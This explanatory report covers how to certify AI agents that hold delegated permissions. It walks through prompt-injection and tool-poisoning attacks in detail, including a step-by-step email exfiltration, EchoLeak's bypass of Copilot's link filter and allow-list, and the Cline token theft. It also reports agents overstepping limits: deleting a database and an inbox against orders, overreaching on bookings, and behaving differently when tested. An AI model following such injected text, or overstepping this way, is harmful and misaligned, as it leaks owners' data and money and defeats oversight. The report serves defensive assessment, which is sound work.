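# Certifying the security of AI agents that act with delegated permissions

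## What agents are lent and what a certificate says

An AI agent is a language model run inside software, called a harness, that lets it call tools and take actions towards a goal. The model by itself only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database, sending a message or making a payment. The agent needs rights to do any of this, and those rights, called delegated permissions, belong to someone else, usually the person or company it works for.

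Most agents also read text written by outsiders, such as incoming email and web pages. An outsider can sometimes word this text to steer the agent, and so use permissions that nobody meant to give away. Companies that want to use agents anyway, and the people who deal with those companies, would like someone independent to check how well an agent resists this. Certification is a formal version of that check, in which a third party states that something meets a published standard. Certifiers have long done this for electrical appliances and for the security departments of large firms, but the way agents work makes them difficult to certify.

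### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and says that every AI agent has the same loop at its core. A user types an instruction, and the harness combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools to form a longer text, the prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The model uses these to generate more tokens, which are converted back into text. That text is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call. If it is a request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user.

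In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project. The model first requests a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and appends the file's contents to the prompt, leaving the existing text unchanged, and the model receives the contents with the next query. One instruction can lead to hundreds of such calls, and when the user writes again, the new prompt includes the earlier messages and tool calls. A sentence that a stranger planted in a file read at the third step is therefore still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the prompt grew so long that the harness replaced it with a shorter version.

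Nothing happens outside the model until the harness, or a service connected to it, runs a call. The harness is therefore a natural place for limits, though they may not cover every tool. Codex has a sandbox that restricts which files and networks a command can access, but it applies only to the command tool that Codex itself supplies. Users can connect other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol through which agents discover and call tools run by separate servers. Bolin notes that these tools must provide their own guardrails. As a result, two companies may run the same agent with quite different protection.

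### Instructions and data in one text

After an agent has made a few tool calls, its prompt contains text from the model's developer, the company that set the agent up, the user, whoever described the tools, and whoever wrote the documents that the tools fetched. Codex attaches a role to each message (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight it should have. Such a role influences what the model does next but does not force it to follow that order of priority.

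Older software can keep commands separate from data. When a website passes a visitor's entry to a database, the programmer can fix the command in advance and send the entry separately, so that the database engine never treats the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token from the text so far, and nothing in this process separates instructions from data. Suppose a recruiter has a model score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may follow that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when, as here,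 the text arrives in content that the system reads during its work.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. This argument is based on how models are built and does not establish how often an attack will work on a given agent. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, mark untrusted passages, and scan for known tricks, all of which can make attacks less likely to succeed. But while an assessor can rule out SQL injection on a website by confirming that it keeps commands separate from user input, they cannot rule out prompt injection this way because a language model has no such separation inside it.

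### The confused deputy

A successful injection can do more harm when an agent has delegated permissions than when it can only write, where the result would be a bad summary or an undeserved interview. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list among likely uses an agent that manages calendars and drafts policy documents for staff. Such an agent needs delegated access to several sources of data at once. They also ask the public a question they had not answered: how does a company establish "least privilege", the fewest rights that will do the job, for an agent whose actions it cannot fully predict when it deploys it? Someone can list the rights a payroll program needs beforehand, but with an agent it is easier to lend more rights than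 most tasks need.

Delegated permissions caused trouble before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use. To let it save them, Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, then let it overwrite the bills.

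The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy traced the fault to a program running with authority from two sources, its invoker and its own licence, with no way to keep them apart. The compiler could not refuse all file names in its own directory, because some users had legitimate reasons to use files there, and a list of forbidden names would have needed an update with every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and permits its use. The customer would give the compiler a key to the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no key to the billing file could not direct anything into it.

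Hardy also asked when the compiler had become faulty. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct when its programmers finished it, and became faulty later, when somebody else gave the compiler its licence. An assessor who had passed the code before then would have been right, but the bills would still have been lost. This is close to the whole problem of certifying agents, because an owner can grant a new permission in a minute without changing the software.

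An agent that obeys a stranger's email is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, but David C sees a decisive difference. A programmer who knows which authority each line of Hardy's compiler should use can write that into the code. An agent's next action comes from a model whose prompt contains both the owner's request and the stranger's text, so David C calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy. Keys of Hardy's kind still help, because an agent without a key to the billing file cannot overwrite it, however confused it gets. But they do not determine on whose behalf the agent uses the keys it has. David C advises assuming the worst case and asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the owner could not accept that outcome, even after ordinary software outside the model has limited what the agent can do, a language model may be the wrong thing to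 use.

### The vocabulary of certification

A standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus, according to the international standards bodies' definition quoted in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). Security standards consist largely of controls, which are safeguards that the standard requires and an assessor can check, such as a rule that employees lose their access on the day they leave.

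In a guide published by NIST, Carnahan and Phelps distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for water pipes might set the pressure a pipe must withstand, while a design standard might require copper of a certain gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave manufacturers free to innovate. For an agent, a performance requirement might cap the share of test attacks that succeed, while a design requirement might make software outside the model hold every payment to a new account until a person approves it. The case for preferring performance requirements is weaker for agents because attackers, unlike water pressure, can adapt, rewording a failed message as often as they like.

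Assessment means gathering evidence, through testing, inspection or an audit of records, and comparing it with the standard. Someone then reviews the evidence and decides whether the standard has been met. The formal statement of that decision is an attestation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, names attestations according to who issues them. A supplier's attestation about its own product is a declaration, while a third party's is certification. A third party is a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control counts as the company itself. Accountants use the word attestation differently, to mean an auditor's signed opinion on what a company has asserted about its controls. A customer who asks for an audit attestation receives a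 report and has to read it to find any exceptions the auditor noted.

Accreditation, one level up, is formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. Accreditation to audit management procedures therefore does not show that a firm can attack a language model. The chain of checking ends with the accreditation bodies. Carnahan and Phelps note that these bodies declare their own conformity to the standard that governs them, though in some systems their peers also examine them.

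Every attestation has a scope, the range of things and characteristics it covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers only the cord will not help, because the heating element may be the dangerous part. An agent's certificate could have the same defect if it covered the data centre and the login page but not what the agent does when it reads a hostile email. Even a certificate with the right scope provides assurance but, according to ISO/IEC, is not by itself a legal guarantee.

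### Four things a certificate can cover

Vendors often display several certificates together, and these may cover different things. The best-known certificate in information security is for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage its security risks. A company that holds the certificate has shown an auditor that it runs such a management system within a stated scope. It may run the system well and still sell an agent that forwards confidential files to anyone who words the request the right way.

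Product certification covers the product itself. Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of information technology, a laboratory examines a particular version of a product against a written statement of its security claims. This is closer to what the buyer of an agent wants to know, but it is awkward to apply to agents because the model, tools and permissions can all change after the evaluation.

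A running service is different again, because the customer never holds a copy and depends on what the provider does each day. Under SOC 2, a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls, either on one date or over a period of months. The result is an audit attestation of the kind described above, although vendors commonly advertise it as a certification.

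A certificate can also cover a person's skill. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a food safety examination for factory workers, and security professionals have their own examinations. Such a certificate is some evidence that the person who configured or tested an agent had the relevant skills, but it is no evidence about the agent itself.

Buyers rely on all of these, mostly because they cannot examine every supplier themselves. Insurers that cover losses from cyberattacks may consider them when deciding whom to insure and at what price. Regulators sometimes make certification a condition of sale. Carnahan and Phelps report that the US communications regulator requires it for radio transmitters and leaves the work to private certifiers it has approved. They consider a supplier's own declaration adequate where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls would deal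 with it. A failure in an agent that can pay invoices will often do more than a little harm, and a supplier cannot recall a payment the way it can recall a faulty product.

### "AI" and "SI" in American documents

American guidance on agents now uses two names for the same technology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order uses the term much more broadly than the technology industry, where superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. As the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), SI takes on the existing federal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions,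 recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The order also calls for a proposal for a new legal definition, so the two terms could later differ in meaning.

The bodies that write security guidance now use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI". On 20 October NIST renamed its project on controls for AI systems *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Two parts of the project will deal with agents. NIST's earlier papers keep their old titles. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines "SI agents" as typically consisting of at least one generative model and software that equips it with tools.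 These are what most readers know as AI agents.

Usage elsewhere is mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same federal web pages in December and reported that California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Wiley expects friction where federal wording differs from international standards and state laws. A company that sells one agent in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels may have to call it SI in its Washington paperwork and AI in its paperwork for Sacramento and Brussels.

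## Deciding what is to be certified and against which threats

A language model without tools can write a convincing letter asking a bank to move money, but it cannot move the money itself. The same model can make the payment if it runs inside a harness that holds the login for a company's bank account. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish these two situations, so a certifier has to start with the system around the model.

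Two accidents show how much an agent's surroundings matter. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that in July 2025 an agent at the startup Replit deleted a live database although its user had told it not to. Later, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence, began deleting Yue's entire inbox and continued despite several attempts to stop it, until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down. Neither case involved an attacker. A chatbot running on the same models might have written something foolish but could not have deleted the data.

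*Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, attributes most agent failures to people giving agents authority they should never have had, rather than to the model. FDD gives no count to support "most", and Yue's agent seems to have failed in both ways. Still, the permissions determined the size of the loss. FDD also points out that NIST's guidance on developing generative AI securely covers only the model, not how people deploy or operate agents. A certificate based on that guidance alone would have the same gap.

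### The certified configuration

A certificate for an agent therefore has to name a certified configuration, the exact combination of model, harness, tools, permissions and settings to which it applies. At a minimum, the certifier should record:

- the model version, as a dated release and not a product name that the developer can attach to a newer model, with the settings that control how randomly it picks tokens
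- the harness and its version, including any filters and the way it shortens long prompts
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions, word for word
- the tools, the descriptions of them that the model reads, and the servers that run them
- the permissions, down to accounts, folders and amounts of money
- the memory, meaning any notes the agent keeps between tasks, and what can write to it
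- the approval rules: which actions wait for a person, which person, and what that person sees before deciding

*SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, recommends fixing nearly the same things for every security test, plus the random seeds, which are the numbers that start a computer's random choices. A tester can fix the seeds to make a run easier to repeat, but a company using the agent normally won't. The agent may therefore take actions that never came up in the test, even if the certificate fixes what goes into it.

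Much of this record could come from the supplier. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation, proposes a mandatory "bill of materials" listing an agent's model, harness, tools and third-party agents, with the origin, version and known weaknesses of each. This would help, but it would list only parts. Two customers with identical parts can set different payment limits, which the certifier would still have to get from each customer.

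Some agents also change their own parts while they run. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with cybersecurity agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that tools may load new software packages as they work and that some agents can create other agents. A certifier has to forbid these changes in the configuration or test them as part of the agent, because otherwise the record may be out of date within the agent's first day of use.

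### The office assistant

As an example, a company of 40 people uses an assistant for its office work. The assistant reads the company's shared mailbox and files, answers routine mail, and pays suppliers' invoices. It can pay up to 500 euros per invoice without approval. For a larger invoice, it prepares the payment and writes a short explanation, and the finance manager approves or rejects the payment. Any employee can give it instructions in a chat window. It keeps notes between tasks, such as which supplier sends invoices late. Its mail, file and payment tools run on three separate MCP servers. It has no tool for browsing the web or running code and does not work with other agents.

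Since any text in the prompt may steer the model, the certifier needs to know who can put text there.

| What the assistant reads | Can an outsider write to it? |
|---|---|
| System prompt | No |
| Employees' instructions | No, unless an employee pastes in outside text |
| Incoming email and attachments, including invoices | Yes, anyone who has the address |
| Shared files | Yes, in part, because employees save outsiders' documents there |
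| List of suppliers and their bank details | Indirectly, when an employee updates it from an email |
| The assistant's own notes | Indirectly, when it notes something an outsider wrote |
| Tool descriptions and results | Yes, whoever runs a tool's server or breaks into it |

The other half of the inventory is what the assistant can do.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Does it reach outsiders? |
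|---|---|---|
| Search mail and files | Nothing to undo | No |
| Write a note to memory | Yes, if somebody notices | No |
| Send mail to an employee | No, though a correction can follow | No |
| Send mail to an outside address | No | Yes |
| Pay an invoice of up to 500 euros | Rarely without the recipient's help | Yes |
| Prepare a larger payment | Yes, until the manager approves it | Only after approval |

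FDD suggests working backwards from harm, using a method Idaho National Laboratory developed for engineers. Engineers name the outcomes the organisation cannot accept, trace every path to them, then change the system to close those paths. For the office assistant, the two tables give four outcomes to start from.

One threat is that confidential mail or files leave in an outgoing message. Another is that money goes to an attacker. The 500-euro limit applies to each invoice, so forty payments of 499 euros could still take 19,960 euros. A test that ends after one fraudulent payment would miss this, so the certifier should test a series of payments and record whether any daily limit applies. The assistant could also write to the company's customers from the company's real address and tell them to pay into a new account. This needs no payment permission and might cost more than everything the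 assistant could pay out itself. Lastly, the finance manager might approve a large fraudulent payment on the assistant's advice. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a case in which an attacker has corrupted an assistant's memory, the assistant reports that a supplier payment meets company policy, and a finance employee approves it.

Some bad outcomes happen without an attacker. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The user had asked only for a booking. Agents that exceed their authority in this way are overreaching, and hostile emails are a poor test for overreach. The certifier should instead give the office assistant ordinary work with an unauthorized shortcut,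 such as a backlog of invoices that it could clear fastest by paying the ones in dispute. FDD acknowledges that nobody can list every unacceptable outcome beforehand, and calls for monitoring and human oversight for the rest.

### Choosing the attacker

A claim that an assistant resisted 99% of attacks means little unless the certifier describes the attacker. The certifier has to specify what the attacker can write, what they know about the defences, and how often they can try, because changing any of these can turn a pass into a failure.

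Whether an assistant should be certified can depend on what the attacker can write to. Suppose its payment tool accepts only account numbers on the supplier list. An attacker who can only send email cannot have money sent to a new account, so the certifier may reasonably pass the assistant for that outcome. But the same assistant fails if the attacker can also get a false number onto the list, perhaps by fooling the employee who maintains it.

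Attackers may also gain access through a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Sending that agent any number of hostile emails would not have tested for this attack. The threat description should also include employees. If the office assistant does not check who is asking, someone with no right to make payments can tell it to make one.

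The attacker's knowledge of a defence matters most when the defence works by recognising attacks. A harness that blocks any email containing phrases common in known prompt injections may stop every message in a public collection of attacks but let through a politely worded malicious instruction at the foot of an invoice. An attacker who knows about the filter would write the polite version. It is hard to justify assuming that attackers lack this knowledge when the product is on open sale, since they can buy a copy and practise on it. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that a company built for its own use, at least until someone who worked on it leaves.

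Retries can change whether an assistant meets a standard. Suppose the standard requires that no more than 1% of attackers obtain a payment, and testing shows that a single hostile email succeeds 0.5% of the time. With one attempt per attacker, the assistant passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Twenty emails give the attacker a chance of about 10%, and two hundred give about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A message that failed once may fail every time, which lowers these figures, while an attacker who learns from each failure will raise them. A shared mailbox accepts mail from anyone all day, so a certifier who assumes a single attempt should be able to identify what prevents further attempts.

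Mallah would add the agent itself to the list of adversaries. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, a risk that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn about. Mallah holds that nobody can call a result valid unless the evaluators controlled for this, and the remedy includes long covert observation under realistic working conditions. Taken strictly, this condition would invalidate many tests, because it is hard to show that a model did not know it was being tested. Any certifier can take the easier step of making the test mailbox look real by including months of routine correspondence.

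### The OWASP list as a checklist

Working backwards from outcomes depends on the certifier's imagination, so it helps to check the result against a list that others drew up. The usual choice comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 specialists. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) ties most of the entries to a real incident or a demonstrated attack.

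| Entry | What goes wrong | Does it apply to the office assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent | Yes, through mail and files |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Yes, especially mail and payments |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority that the task or the person asking should not have | Yes, any employee can instruct it |
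| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component is malicious or compromised | Yes, through the three tool servers |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent produces or runs harmful code | No, as long as it has no tool that runs code |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False information stays and affects later tasks | Yes, through its notes |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | No, as long as it works alone |
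| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | No, unless other software acts on its output unchecked |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful on the agent's word | Yes, the finance manager |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Yes, including overreach |

Every "no" in the table depends on the configuration. If the company connects a tool that runs code, ASI05 applies from that day, so the certificate should list each exclusion as a condition.

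The entries overlap, so a supplier's claim to protect against "nine of the ten" is a poor measure of security. One hostile invoice could redirect the assistant (ASI01), lead it to misuse the mail tool (ASI02) and leave a false note in its memory (ASI06). Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the Replit database deletion under rogue agents, though it could as easily illustrate excessive permissions.

OWASP's list is also incomplete. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compares several security frameworks and ranks OWASP's first, as the only one designed for agents, but puts its coverage at 65.3%. The comparison concerns multi-agent systems, so the gap may be smaller for a single assistant.

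OWASP does not appear to have revised the agentic list since. In 2026 it revised its separate list for applications built on language models and moved "excessive agency", its name for giving a model too much freedom to act, from sixth place to third (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems…*). In November it also issued *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for people who build and defend agents.

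### Lighter and heavier tests

Testing against informed attackers who can retry is expensive, and not every agent justifies it. Mallah proposes setting the depth of an assessment by how independently the agent works, how far its authority extends, how much harm it could cause, and where it runs. A read-only research assistant inside a company would get a much lighter assessment than a group of agents that manage money and can make payments.

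The office assistant could come in either form. If the company buys a version that only reads mail and shows summaries to employees, the certifier would check that it has no way to send anything out, and would run a modest set of attacks to see whether an outsider can distort a summary. For the full version, the certifier would need to test it against attackers who know the defences and can retry, a compromised tool server, and a series of small payments. They would also need to test what the finance manager sees before approving a large payment.

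The tier should depend on the most harmful action the agent can take, even if it rarely takes it. The assistant might spend nearly all its time on summaries and still be able to write to every customer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest of these to use. A company can estimate how often an assistant will accidentally pay an invoice twice, but an attacker will look for any path the company left undefended because it seemed too unlikely.

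The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action, which probably rules out the full assistant. Mallah would require approval for every action that is irreversible or reaches outsiders, which here includes every email to a customer. An assistant held to that rule would save less work, and someone approving two hundred emails a day may soon stop reading them, so companies will be tempted to relax the rule. A certifier should put an assistant like this one in the top tier, even if its owner sees it as a clerical tool with limited authority.

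### True and useless certificates

A certifier could truthfully report that the assistant's model resisted 99% of attacks in a chat window with no tools, or that the whole assistant made no improper payments in a test with the payment tool turned off. The certifier could also test the assistant with an empty memory and a folder of three harmless documents. A buyer could not learn from any of these tests whether an invoice from a stranger could cause the assistant to pay it.

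Mallah makes the same complaint about certifying agents one at a time, and warns of "a false sense of security". If the company adds a purchasing agent that tells the office assistant which invoices to pay, both agents may hold valid certificates even though nobody has tested whether the assistant would follow instructions from a hijacked purchasing agent. In the agencies' imaginary company, other agents gradually came to rely on the purchasing agent's output, but the company reviewed that agent's permissions only once, when deploying it.

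A sound way to set a certificate's boundary is to trace each unacceptable outcome back from the action through the tool, the approval rule, the harness and the model to every source of text that could have prompted it. Everything on that path belongs inside the boundary. The certifier cannot inspect all of it, and should list the parts it cannot inspect, such as the bank's own computers or the model's training data, as assumptions. A wide boundary costs more to assess, and a change to any part inside it may void the certificate. Suppliers therefore have a legitimate reason to prefer a narrow boundary, but those who pay for the assessment and propose its scope also have an incentive to leave out whatever they expect to fail. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer can compare its list of tools and permissions with their own installation, because a certificate that doesn't list the payment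 tool doesn't cover an agent that has one.

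## How agents come to misuse their permissions

The office assistant could send a confidential contract to a stranger because of agent hijacking or overreach. Agent hijacking is an indirect prompt injection that succeeds in making the agent take a harmful action. For example, someone outside the company might write an email that leads the assistant to send the contract. Overreach needs no attacker. An employee might ask the assistant to settle a dispute with a supplier, and it might send the contract because that looked like the quickest way to finish. The mail log entry would be identical in both cases. A certifier who has tested for one problem still knows very little about the other.

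### One hostile email, step by step

Suppose an outsider wants the company's supplier contracts. They pose as a new supplier and email the shared mailbox, attaching an invoice and including a passage that asks the assistant to send recent contracts to an outside address.

The company's mail server first confirms that the email comes from the domain in the sender's address, which the attacker registered. The malware scanner looks for harmful code and finds only a PDF and some text. The spam filter looks for signs of bulk mail and finds none, because the attacker sent one message to one company. The email passes all three checks, which are designed to protect people and their computers.

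The next morning, an employee asks the assistant to deal with the new mail. The model requests a mailbox search, and the mail server checks the assistant's access token, a string of characters that proves its right to connect. The token is genuine and permits reading mail, and the company bought the assistant to read mail from strangers.

The harness then adds the email to the prompt. Nothing there reliably separates the outsider's passage from the employee's request, and no conventional check applies. If the company runs an injection filter, it may catch or miss the passage, depending on the wording. If the model treats the passage as part of the job, it next outputs a request to search the shared files for contracts.

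The file server checks that request against the assistant's permissions. It returns the files because the assistant may read the contracts folder, which it needs to answer suppliers' questions. The model then requests an email to the attacker's address with the contracts attached. The mail tool confirms that the address is well formed and that the assistant may write to outsiders, which it does routinely. Software that scans outgoing mail for card numbers finds none. The 500-euro limit doesn't apply because the email transfers no money, and the mail tool sends the contracts to the attacker.

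Every action passed the checks because the assistant had the right to take it. The checks did not cover whose text had led to the action, the same gap that let Tymshare's compiler overwrite the bills. An investigator reading the log will see a trusted account carrying out an employee's request.

A hijacked assistant may still do the employee's job well. The tests in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, give the agent a legitimate "user task" and plant a malicious "injection task" in the data it will read. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the injection task, whether or not it also completes the user task. An employee who checks only that the mail was answered will notice nothing wrong, so a certifier has to check separately whether the attack succeeded.

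### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of this kind in a commercial product is EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack in *EchoLeak* and identified the safeguard that failed at each stage.

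The attacker in this case has no login and cannot query Copilot, and can only email someone who uses it. Copilot can read that person's mail and files. When the person asks a question, Copilot retrieves passages that seem relevant, some of them from outsiders' emails, and adds them to the prompt. Copilot cannot send email on its own, so an assessor who lists its tools might conclude that it cannot leak data.

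Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming content for prompt injections, but it let the hostile email through. The email was worded like an ordinary business request to its human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email along with internal material, the model followed the email's instructions and picked out the most sensitive details in its context.

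To get those details out, the instructions had the model write them into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers made it the address of an image, which the chat window loads automatically, sending the data in the request. The window may load content only from a list of approved sites, which should have blocked the request. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside pages to make previews, and this service passed the request on to the attacker's server.

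The email also told Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen, at most, something that looked like a broken image.

Aim Security reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while NIST's National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. A certification rule that failed any product with a flaw above 9 would have failed Copilot under Microsoft's score but not under the database's.

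Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to extract data from a product in use. "Weaponized" is a strong word, since only researchers are known to have done this and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. The demonstration still matters because more than 10,000 businesses had adopted the product, and it worked despite several existing defences against such injections.

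An earlier version of this attack required the user to click a link. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found in February 2024 that a malicious email could make the same product search a user's inbox and hide what it found in the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, but six months later Aim Security had a version that needed no click. Microsoft had blocked one way for data to leave, but the model could still follow instructions in an email.

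The previous section's list of the office assistant's actions covers searching, mail, notes and payments. If the chat window loads images from the web, displaying an answer is also an action that reaches outsiders, and the certifier needs to add it to the list.

A certifier can also miss a leak by monitoring only the network of the company that uses the agent. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, an email with hidden instructions could lead it to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might show no trace of the request, because it came from the provider's servers.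 The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again nobody has reported victims.

### Attacks in 2026

By 2026, real attackers were trying similar things. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. These pages show what the attackers intended, but not whether any agent sent a payment.

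A break-in at Cline, which makes a popular coding assistant, reached users. Cline's developers used an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, the site where they keep their code. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that this agent could run commands and edit files, and that any GitHub user could trigger it by opening a report. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered that a report could be worded to make the agent give up the project's secret tokens.

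On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the computer of anyone who installed the package. Cline replaced the package and cancelled the token about eight hours later.

How the intruder got the token is less certain than what they did with it. The Hacker News (2026) described Khan's discovery but reported that nobody knew who was behind the breach or what they wanted. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the intruder came across Khan's trial attack in public before Khan announced it and used the injection to steal the release secrets. If that is right, a sentence in a bug report led to unwanted software on users' machines.

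Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs judged the breach's overall impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. The independent investigation rejected a low rating and called the breach "as high as it gets". The higher rating is the better guide for a certifier, because the damage was small only as a result of what the intruder chose to install. The intruder could have used the same token to release anything else just as easily. The agent also had a path to the keys for releasing the product, even though its job was sorting bug reports, which sounds like clerical work that merits only a light assessment.

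An attacker can sometimes use an agent's permissions without planting any text for the model to read. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it did not check that the click came from a person, so another extension could fake it. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, a fake click could make it read their data silently. Training the model to resist injections would not have helped, because the model received what appeared to be a normal request from its user. The office assistant takes orders through a chat window, so a certifier should find out what else can enter orders there.

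### Tools that carry instructions

A tool server gives an agent a description of each tool and the result of each call. The harness puts the descriptions into the prompt so that the model knows what it can call. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a description or a result to make the agent misuse that tool or another one.

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by the AI security company Invariant Labs, which warned that software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor was susceptible. The programmer Simon Willison explained the idea the same month with a tool that adds two numbers but also has a field for a note. The tool's description tells the model to fill that field with the contents of a private file. The user still gets the correct sum, but whoever runs the tool also receives the file.

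Having a person approve each tool call, as many companies do, fails if the malicious tool never has to run. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) shows that a server can influence the model before anyone has called one of its tools, because the harness loads the tool descriptions when it connects to the server. The server doesn't need a connection to the company's other servers either, because the model reads all the descriptions together and can follow one server's descriptions when it calls another server's tools. In the office assistant's case, whoever controls the file server could use its descriptions to steer how the assistant uses mail or payments, although the file server has no permission to use either.

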